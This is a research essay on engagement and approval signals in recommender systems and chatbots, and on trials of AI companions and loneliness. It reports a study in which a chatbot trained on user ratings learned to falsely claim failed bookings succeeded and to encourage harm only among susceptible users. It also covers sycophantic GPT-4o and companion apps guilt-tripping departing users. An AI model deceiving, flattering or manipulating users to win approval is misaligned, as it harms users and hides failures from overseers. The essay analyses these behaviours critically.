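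Li and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that the six-hour measure can't distinguish someone who returns because the assistant was useful from someone who returns because it wasn't. If the instructions for resetting a router fail and the user comes back an hour later to complain, the measure counts a success, as queries per user did during the Bing bug. They therefore say that the score should never decide a launch and should not be used to measure welfare. But if live tests also judge versions by engagement, using the score carefully won't make the decision reflect users' needs.

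### When the user says goodbye

Under Chai's first rule, the last two replies before a user leaves always count as failures. A kind "sleep well" to someone who has to get up at six gets the same label as a reply so dull that the user closes the app. A reward model trained on these labels will tend to give higher scores to replies that keep users in the conversation.

Some chatbots encourage people to keep talking. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, draws examples from interviews with people in romantic relationships with AI, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's own conversations on Character.ai. Some companion chatbots told users not to go. When one user mentioned a nine o'clock curfew, the chatbot answered that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt. General-purpose chatbots often praised the question, answered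 it and then offered to do something else.

The offer may be useful, for example when someone who asked for one potato recipe would like another. The examples are also a selection, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and co-authors recorded how six popular companion apps answered 1,200 goodbyes. Around four in ten replies used an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye as a plain farewell did, but that baseline is low, because few people have much to add after a plain farewell.

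Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, accounted for the extra engagement. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the deliberate part of the user had already decided to leave, so the additional messages are poor evidence that she was getting what she came for. The tactics could also lose a company customers, because people who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to quit the app.

None of this shows that the apps learned these lines from users' reactions. A developer could have written them into a character's instructions, or the model could have picked them up from fiction. A company that trains its model to get users to send another message would have little reason to find and remove the lines.

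### Training on approval

A thumbs-up looks safer than a message count because the user is at least giving an opinion. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a chatbot on these ratings. They started with a small model that already had safety training and used other language models to play the users. The simulated users rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the researchers trained the chatbot on the results, and the cycle repeated.

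In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often said the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved when they got it, so the chatbot learned to encourage them.

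The researchers had designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so it is not surprising that the chatbot learned it. The result of another experiment was more worrying. Only 2% of users in the therapy setting approved of harmful encouragement, but the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and gave it only to them, while behaving well with everyone else.

The effect on average approval would be hard to notice. If approval among the susceptible 2% rose from 20% to 90%, the overall rate would rise by only 1.4 percentage points. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original.

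Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot learned instead to steer users away from booking, which is harder to catch.

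The study had no real users, and the researchers call one of their other settings unrealistic, so the results can't tell us how often this would happen in a product. But the study shows that a simple training method can lead a chatbot to single out the few people whose approval is easiest to win by harming them, if such people exist and the chatbot can recognise them.

OpenAI had a less extreme form of the problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with and flattered users too much. OpenAI said it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and began restoring the previous version the following Monday.

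The update had added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

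Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

The case is good evidence that a company can release a worse chatbot because its users approve of it. It is weaker evidence of how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report a test that removed one change at a time.

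### What agreeable advice does to people

Someone who asks whether she was right to send an angry message usually needs an outside view, although she may be hoping for support. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The Decoder describes someone who asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top Reddit answer said that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to tidy up and blamed the park.

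Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. They describe two experiments in detail in a 2025 preprint of the study. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves as the writer of a post about a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either agreed with that judgement or took the writer's side. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had told one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

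The table shows how people who got the sycophantic version differed from those who got the other one.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (7-point scale) | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right (7-point scale) | −1.45 points | −0.49 points |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

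The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Participants described the sycophantic chatbot as fair and objective about as often as the non-sycophantic one, so they may not have realised that they weren't getting an outside view. A company that chose between the two chatbots by approval or expected return visits would pick the one that left people less willing to repair the relationship.

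The study's design probably exaggerates how much difference a better chatbot would make. The comparison chatbot was told to treat the person as in the wrong, so its advice wasn't balanced. People preferred flattery to that, but they might like a fair-minded chatbot as much as the flattering one. We also can't tell how much of the gap came from one chatbot making people more stubborn and how much from the other making them more apologetic.

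Less willingness to apologise isn't always a harm either. In the second experiment, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured only what people said they intended to do straight after the conversation. Someone unwilling to apologise then may have done so the next morning, but the experiments didn't follow participants for that long.

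### When approval is a good signal

For many requests, approval is a good sign that the chatbot helped. If someone asks a chatbot to fix a program and finds that the fix works, her thumbs-up is good evidence that she got what she needed. The same applies if she asks for a shorter version of an email, because she can judge it herself. OpenAI says that user ratings are often useful and that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Chai's results also support paying attention to complaints, since avoiding replies that people rejected raised retention twice as much as prolonging the conversation did.

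A user's rating is most informative when she can check the result before rating it, and when the answer she would like to hear can't take the place of the one she needs. Common requests vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Request | What would show that the reply helped | When the user can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Fix this program | It runs and gives correct results | Within minutes, if she tests it properly |
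| Book this flight | The airline has her booking | When she looks for the confirmation |
| Is this rash harmless? | The rash clears up, or a doctor agrees | Days or weeks later |
| Was I right in this quarrel? | She understands what happened and acts on it | Weeks later, or never |
| Keep me company | She is less lonely | She may feel better at once, but loneliness can take weeks to change |

Even users' ratings of code can be unreliable, because a program can run and still give wrong answers. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and co-authors in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their factual answers and code. In the flight-booking simulation, users rated the chatbot before they could discover that they had no ticket. A company could make both kinds of rating more reliable by waiting to ask for them until the user has tested the program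 or received the booking confirmation.

Waiting helps less with the quarrel, because the woman may never find out how her colleague would have answered a gentler message. Ratings for such requests go into the same pool as ratings for code, and the mix can change. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Thumbs-up ratings had mostly come from people who could check the answer, but a growing share now came from people who couldn't.

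## Do conversations with an AI make people less lonely?

A chatbot can cheer someone up within minutes, but finding out whether she has become less lonely takes weeks. Loneliness is the best-tested case of this difference between feeling better briefly and a lasting change. Results depend a good deal on how long researchers follow people and what they compare the chatbot with.

Most of the trials use some version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. In the full scale, people rate how often they feel each of 20 statements describes them, such as "I lack companionship" and "There is no one I can turn to". Because the statements are about life in general, the answers are a better guide to a person's underlying state than a mood rating taken straight after a chat. Mood can still affect them, since someone who has just had a pleasant evening may describe her whole life more favourably. Several studies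 separately measure how much time people spend with others, because a person can feel lonely in a full house.

### Relief within a week

Julian De Freitas and co-authors found that people felt less lonely after a session with an AI companion, and that loneliness also fell over a week of use (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, *Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026).

The woman in the new city benefits if she talks to a chatbot for ten minutes at eleven at night, feels less alone and goes to sleep. The result over a week suggests that the comfort lasts beyond the novelty of the first session. But a week is too short for her to make friends, or to lose touch with the ones she has.

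Durham University Business School's *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem* offers an explanation of why some people get this comfort and others don't. It describes one qualitative and four quantitative studies with 1,447 people in Britain and the United States. Users felt more accepted and connected, and thought better of themselves, when they saw the AI as attentive, non-judgemental and responsive to their needs, a perception the researchers call *synthetic mindfulness*. Belonging and self-esteem were both associated with less loneliness.

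These are associations, so causation may partly run in the opposite direction. Someone who already feels she belongs may find it easier to see a chatbot as attentive. The original explanation is still plausible, and it fits what companion users often say about being able to talk without fear of judgement.

Varqa Shamsi Bahar, who led the research, thinks AI companions help most with loneliness caused by a particular event, such as a move to a new place, which fits the woman in the new city quite well. He also thinks the help should be temporary and should not replace human relationships. If he is right, her visits to a companion that worked well for her would decline over the following months.

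### Two weeks with a chatbot or a stranger

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and co-authors tested whether the comfort lasts by comparing a chatbot with a human being. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, a release from the University of British Columbia, describes their trial with 296 students in their first term at university. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three daily activities for two weeks:

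- texting another first-year student, whom the researchers had picked at random
- chatting with "Sam", an AI that they had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend
- writing a one-sentence journal entry.

Students who chatted with Sam reported less negative mood afterwards than students who wrote in the journal. But they did no better than the journal writers on the loneliness scale at the end of the two weeks. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely.

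Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. Students were more likely to respond in kind to a person, and Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they get to care for someone else. A chatbot doesn't need their support. This is a reasonable guess, but the trial didn't test it. A test could, for example, prevent some of the human pairs from supporting each other. Human partners also had the advantage of starting university at the same time as the students, so they could complain about the same lectures and become friends after the study.

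The students' behaviour after the trial gives some support to retention as a measure. Those with a human partner were the most likely to continue, followed by those with Sam and then those with the journal. A company using retention to choose between the human partner and the chatbot would have chosen the one that reduced loneliness. It would also have ranked Sam above the journal, which matches their effects on mood, but the two did not differ in their effect on loneliness.

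UBC quotes Dunn as warning that students have many chances to meet people and that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults. The researchers also stress that the chatbot did not make anyone lonelier.

### Three weeks with Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested Replika, one of the most popular commercial companion chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika for at least ten minutes a day or to play word games such as Wordle for the same amount of time. After 21 days, among the 155 people who completed the study, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in *social health*, a broader measure that covers friendships, family and a sense of belonging.

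The trial had about 78 people in each group, so a simple comparison would miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations roughly half the time. A difference of that size is about the average benefit of the psychological interventions that Allcott and colleagues compared with leaving Facebook. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit or harm over three weeks, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones.

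The chatbot users did report a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players after one and two weeks. After the first week, they averaged 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.46 for the word-game players. The difference was gone by the end of the third week. A wish for company could lead someone to ring a friend or to open the app again, and the trial doesn't show which happened.

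Users' reports of benefit were a poor guide to their measured social health. People who saw Replika as more humanlike tended to say that it had improved their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends, but they did not score significantly better on social health. They might have noticed a change that the scale was not sensitive enough to detect, or Replika might have been what Max-Neef calls a pseudo-satisfier, giving them a pleasant sense of connection without meeting their need for it.

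*Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, examined 36,027 messages and replies from the conversations of 52 Replika users in this trial. Users' satisfaction did not correlate with their wellbeing, though with only 52 people the analysis could have missed a moderate correlation. Negative self-talk, emotional distress and rumination were among the things associated with greater satisfaction. A chatbot trained on these users' approval might therefore learn to produce more conversations in which people dwell on their troubles.

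The trial also offers some reassurance about addiction. Four weeks after it ended, only 22% of the chatbot group told Guingrich and Graziano they had kept using Replika, while 62% of the other group said they had kept playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that this complicates the view of AI companions as inherently addictive. But most of the people assigned to Replika hadn't been looking for a companion, and those who are may find it much harder to stop.

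### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, which researchers at MIT ran with OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

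Loneliness fell very slightly over the month, and so did the time people spent with others. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so neither change can be attributed to it. As Fang and colleagues point out, holidays or the time of year could have caused both.

People randomly assigned the expressive voice talked to ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, 42% longer than the 4.35 minutes of those assigned text. A company choosing between the two by time spent would have chosen the voice. But *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), another version of the paper, reports that none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

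The March 2025 version reported that voice users ended up slightly less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. This comparison is hard to interpret because the voice itself changed how long people talked. Talking for six minutes was typical for voice users but unusually long for text users, so matching people on time compares typical voice users with unusually keen text users, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

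Both versions found that people who chose to use ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. The differences were small. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but they couldn't adjust for everything that happened during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and become lonelier, even if the conversations helped.

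### A warmer chatbot for a month

The most detailed trial was designed to isolate the effect of one feature, how actively an AI tries to form a relationship with the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) call an AI *relationship-seeking* if it jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, confides in the user and shows that it is invested in them. The team included researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

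They controlled this behaviour with a *steering vector*. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in layers before it produces a reply. The researchers used thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one reserved, to find another list of numbers, the steering vector. Adding it to the model's own numbers at a particular layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes reserved replies more likely.

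They can also set a dose by multiplying the list by a number before adding it. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, the model, Meta's Llama 3.1, behaved as usual. It was warmest at 1 and most formal at −1.

Written instructions such as "be warm and friendly" would have been simpler, but users can override them. When the researchers simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

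In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 of them reached the final session. The researchers also randomly chose whether each person discussed emotional topics or debated government policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had only one session and, about a month later, answered questions again.

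The next table compares people who used a relationship-seeking version (0.5 or 1) with those who used a reserved one (−0.5 or −1). Ratings range from 0 to 100, and the two health measures are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference for relationship-seeking AI | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | Still no clear difference |
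| Positive mood after a conversation | +2.5 points | The relationship-seeking AI's effect on mood weakened |
| Feeling that the AI understood them | +10.3 points | Fell for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points | Rose for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 points | Measured before and after the month |
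| Emotional health | 0.00 | Measured before and after the month |
| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04, not significant | Measured before and after the month |

Over the weeks, people found the warm versions less engaging and came to like the reserved ones more. A company that tested them on a single conversation would therefore have overestimated how much people would later prefer the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues see this as a problem for training methods that rely on people's approval of single conversations.

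Ratings of engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at the moderate dose of 0.5, not with the warmest version. The researchers also scored 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28. Another AI model did the scoring, so the exact figure is uncertain, but ordinary assistants appear to have moved towards the level at which people become most attached.

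### Wanting the AI more while liking it less

The researchers used these repeated ratings to look for the separation of wanting and liking that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction. They measured liking by daily ratings of how likeable and engaging people found the AI, and wanting by weekly ratings of how sad people were that the conversations had ended. They then estimated whether each measure was rising or falling for each person.

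| | Liked the AI more over time | Liked the AI less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Sadder at the end of each week over time | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Less sad over time | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues studied a sample chosen to resemble the British population in age, gender and race. In that sample, 23.0% of people wanted the AI more while liking it less, and so showed what the researchers call signals of dependency.

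The percentage is, however, lower than it would be if the two trends were unrelated. Sadness rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 41%, so 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would have shown both by chance. The lower actual share means that wanting and liking mostly moved together, as they usually do. The classification also ignores the size of the changes, so someone whose liking slipped by a fraction of a point counts the same as someone who came to find the AI tedious.

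The random assignment provides better evidence. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people given a relationship-seeking AI than among those given a reserved one, or about one extra person in every 23. It was about 9 points more common among people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking AI than among those who debated policy with a reserved one, or about one extra person in every 11. So the AI's design does seem to make the pattern more common, though most people in every group didn't show it.

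Sadness that the conversations are over is also an imperfect measure of the urge that Robinson and Berridge call wanting, because a person can be sad at an ending without feeling that urge. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI, and some may have been sorry that a pleasant routine was ending. More than nine in ten said they had enjoyed taking part.

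To measure behaviour as well as self-reports, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would be shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it. They had reported much more sadness than those who didn't, at 65.6 points compared with 35.9. But people with the most reserved version also said goodbye quite often, and there was no clear difference overall between relationship-seeking and reserved versions, so some participants were probably being polite.

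### What the month did for people's health

Relationship-seeking AI had no discernible effect on emotional health, which combined measures of depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The trial was large enough to narrow the range of plausible effects to between −0.05 and 0.05 standard deviations. For social health, which combined loneliness with contact with friends and family, the range was −0.02 to 0.10. Relationship-seeking AI is therefore unlikely to have a moderate benefit over four weeks.

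These figures compare a warm AI with a reserved one. Everyone in the main trial had an AI to talk to, so the figures don't show whether talking to an AI was better than not talking to one. To test this, Kirk and colleagues compared people who had talked to an AI for a month with people who had only one session. Those who had debated policy for a month had slightly better emotional health than the single-session group, but those who had discussed their emotions were no better off.

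The researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so this second comparison is weaker. Both groups came from the same pool, but people willing to do 21 sessions may differ from people who sign up for one, for instance by having more free time or a steadier routine.

In the main trial, which assigned topics at random, people who discussed their emotions ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. This is surprising because the emotional conversations dealt with participants' actual problems. Talking about their worries every day may have kept those worries in mind. Or debating policy may have been more stimulating, in which case the people who discussed their emotions missed a benefit but weren't harmed. The researchers prefer the second explanation, but it depends on the comparison between the two trials.

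The steering vector increased sycophancy as well as warmth. In tests, sycophancy rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as the dose went from −1.5 to 1.5, a wider range than the trial used. The warm versions in the trial were therefore probably also more inclined to agree with people. An equally warm chatbot that was willing to disagree might affect users' friendships differently, especially when a user tells it about a quarrel.

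### Do the conversations replace people?

Even if an AI neither cures loneliness nor directly causes it, it could still affect loneliness by replacing time with other people. If the woman in the new city spends an evening with a chatbot, she can't spend it at the choir. Researchers call this *displacement*. It tends to build up slowly, so a trial of a few weeks might not detect it.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn used a year of panel data to study both directions, because lonely people may turn to AI and AI may make people lonelier. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues cite the study in *Living with AI Companions* (2026) among those that link AI companions with greater loneliness, problematic reliance or less contact with people offline. Panel data can show whether loneliness or AI use came first, but something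 else, such as a bereavement or a lost job, may have led to both.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to fictional characters, mentors and romantic partners, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and a year later they also used them more for companionship and told them more about themselves. Intensive users were more likely to still be using the chatbots at all, but people who had come mainly for companionship were no more likely than others to have continued.

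Heavier continued use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, which the researchers measured with questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, belonging and support. Time with other people accounted for most of this link. Users whose intensity of use was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and each standard deviation less of that time was associated with wellbeing about 0.14 lower. Multiplying these gives a drop in wellbeing of roughly 0.02, which is a very small effect for the average user even if the whole chain is causal.

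This link may not be causal. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with later chatbot use and later wellbeing, so they can't tell which changed first. A user whose closest friend had moved away would see fewer people, feel worse and have more time for Character.AI. Nearly two-thirds of the sample also dropped out, which adds to the uncertainty. Most of them had left the recruitment platform, but heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for the differences they had measured, but couldn't correct for any others.

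Lujain Ibrahim and co-authors reported in 2026 that sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying over time, so an AI might do more than take up time that people would have spent with each other. Someone used to talking to an AI, which has no day of its own to talk about, may have less patience when a friend wants to talk about hers.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

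The strongest evidence for displacement comes from people who weren't using AI for company. Between May and July 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether people had sent messages to ChatGPT from other devices. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

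People in the two-week group became less lonely than those in the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person and felt they had more support. Among those who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. There was no clear effect on mood or wider wellbeing at either point.

Participants' written answers suggest how this might have happened. Some asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. In about 8% of the answers, participants mentioned turning to people in this way, and in 19% they described seeking more company in general. The largest group, 42%, reported little or no change in their social lives.

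A chatbot can meet one need while reducing the time a person spends talking to others, which is a different problem from failing to provide company itself. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken, when she would once have rung her sister and talked for twenty minutes. The answer is right and meets her instrumental need, but she misses the conversation. Max-Neef's term *inhibiting satisfier*, for something that meets one need and curtails another, describes this better than his *pseudo-satisfier*. The answer would deserve a thumbs-up, but no rating of it would reveal the lost call.

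The evidence has several weaknesses. If deactivation had no effect, a result this strong for loneliness would still arise by chance about 3 times in 100, so the statistical evidence is not very strong. Participants knew how long they had to abstain, and the two-week group could earn $80 for doing so, while the one-day group could earn less than $6. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group, though Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this difference.

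Displacement does not fully explain two other findings. People who used AI for more minutes a day did not benefit more from stopping, although those who had been using ChatGPT for more months or years did. The difference in loneliness also persisted after people could use AI again, even though there was no clear difference in use between the groups among those who shared their ChatGPT records. Perhaps two weeks of asking other people for help had restored habits that lasted. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with a longer follow-up.

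### Why the results differ

Studies disagree in large part because they compared AI with different things. In an invented example, first-year students score 50 on a loneliness scale in September, where higher means lonelier. Two weeks later, students who write a daily journal score 47, because they have met people in their classes. Students who talk to a chatbot also score 47, and students who text a stranger score 44.

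The chatbot users' loneliness fell by 3 points, but they did no better than the journal writers and 3 points worse than the students who texted strangers. All three results are correct, but someone deciding whether to use the chatbot should compare it with what she would otherwise do. The woman in the new city might have no one to text at eleven at night, when an improvement in mood is better than nothing, but at seven in the evening she might be choosing between the chatbot and the choir.

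Timing explains more of the disagreement. The benefits that De Freitas and co-authors found appeared within a session or a week. Most randomised trials that tested for a benefit after two to four weeks found none, and the year-long studies weren't randomised. So no one has randomly assigned people to an AI companion for long enough to see whether they make fewer friends.

Participants in the trials also spent little time talking to the AI. In the study by Fang and colleagues, they averaged about five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour. Results may be different, for better or worse, for people who spend whole evenings with an AI companion, but it would be hard to justify assigning anyone to do that.

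The studies also measure different things under similar names. An AI has plausibly helped if a person feels heard, is in a better mood, believes they belong or scores as less lonely on the UCLA scale, but a person can feel heard and be in a better mood without scoring as less lonely. Combining these measures can hide a change in one of them. Kirk and colleagues, for example, combine loneliness and the number of friends and relatives people see into a single score, which might not change if an AI made people feel less lonely while they saw fewer friends.

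The results may also depend on who takes part. Two-thirds of the participants in the month-long British trial had not used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and many of them probably had enough company already, which would leave a chatbot little loneliness to relieve. People who seek out AI companions may have more to gain, but they may also have fewer friends to draw them back to other people if talking to a chatbot every evening becomes a habit. Guingrich and Graziano looked separately at 31 chatbot users whose loneliness, self-esteem and mental health suggested that they were vulnerable. These users did not report a greater effect on their social lives than the others did, but a group of 31 is too small to settle whether vulnerable users are affected differently.

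Finally, these studies mostly test conversations with an AI, and few show what happens when a company optimises an AI for engagement. Li, Dunn and co-authors built Sam to be supportive. Kirk and colleagues set how warm their versions were and did not train them to bring people back. Replika and Character.AI are commercial products whose makers presumably want people to return, but the studies don't establish how those companies trained their chatbots or what they measured. Chai did choose its chatbot's replies for engagement, but its study did not measure loneliness.

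## Would better signals bring these systems closer to the need?

A company that accepts that engagement is only a partial proxy still needs some signal for ranking posts and training chatbots. It could use people's opinions of individual posts, which platforms have collected for years. It could also go further and check weeks later whether users are less lonely, though this is still mostly a proposal.

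Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) gathered much of the public evidence on alternatives to engagement signals in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They held a one-day workshop for 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions, and considered what the participants said alongside leaked documents and published studies. Some of their conclusions rest only on participants' reports about their own companies, which outsiders can't check.

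### Asking people about single posts

A platform can ask a small random sample of users a question about a post, such as whether it was worth their time. Most posts never get an answer, so the platform trains a model to predict what each user would say about each post. The platform then adds this prediction to the ranking formula, alongside predicted likes and replies. YouTube does this with its satisfaction surveys, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they were using surveys about single items.

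A survey can separate what someone looked at from what she thought of it. The woman in the new city might read a quarrel to the end and then say it wasn't worth her time. Surveying a random sample of users also gives quiet users as much weight as busy ones, whereas likes and comments often come mostly from a small share of users.

The predictions are fairly weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that the predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If the relationship is linear, posts with predictions 2 standard deviations above average would get answers only 0.4 standard deviations above average. Such predictions are still useful to a platform choosing among thousands of posts, but they are a poor guide to what one person thinks of one post. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some subjects than for others.

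Answers depend on the wording too. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and people give most things a 4 or 5 out of 5, so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" through three grades of "good" to "absolutely outstanding". Asking whether a post makes you angry can produce quite different results from asking whether it would make people angry. A company can therefore try several questions and keep the one it likes best. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That may have been sensible, but it made the survey a less independent check on those measures.

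When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. In the Twitter simulation by Milli and colleagues, ranking by what people said they wanted left readers happier and less angry, though it showed them less from the other political side. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models correlated with better long-term retention, but others did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this.

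Even perfect predictions would capture only a person's judgement of each post. The woman might sincerely say that each of thirty funny videos was worth her time and still regret the hour she spent on them.

### Waiting to see who stays

Retention can reflect that regret, because a user who keeps regretting her evenings may eventually leave. Cunningham and colleagues describe three changes whose early results were misleading.

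| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube began to maximise watch time as well as clicks in 2012 | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube moved "trashy" and tabloid-style videos down | Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and overtaken the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality measures, such as one against clickbait, from a test group's ranking | Users saw about 0.4% more posts after one month | Users were less active overall after two years |

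These results are encouraging for people who expect companies to gain from treating users well. A team that judged the Facebook change after a month would have kept the clickbait and later lost activity because of it. But the results are public only because companies chose to publish them or someone leaked them, so they don't show how often better content benefits the company.

Few teams can wait two years for a result, so companies try to predict retention from what they can measure in a few weeks. Suppose past data show that each extra visit in two weeks goes with a chance of still using the app a year later that is 2 percentage points higher, and each press of a "see less" button with one that is 3 points lower. A new ranking adds 0.5 visits and 0.4 button presses per user. The forecast change in retention is

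0.5 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2 percentage points

although visits alone would have suggested a gain of 1 point. The economist Susan Athey and her co-authors call a combined forecast of this kind a *surrogate index*. Like the surrogates in medical trials, it can mislead if the new ranking also affects retention in ways that the signals miss.

Platforms have not agreed on how to estimate such numbers. Comparing users in past data gives precise estimates, but people who press "see less" may differ from other users in ways that also affect whether they stay. Experiments avoid this bias but take too long. Ten ranking weights with three values each would give 59,049 combinations, and a company would have to test each one for months.

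Even a perfect forecast of retention would not distinguish between users' reasons for coming back. The *Digital Addiction* experiment suggested that part of normal use is habit, and a feature that strengthens the habit could raise retention without giving users anything they value. A user who leaves because she has found the friends she wanted also counts as a loss. Retention is therefore more useful for detecting bad content than for showing that a user's need has been met.

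### Reading value from the timing of visits

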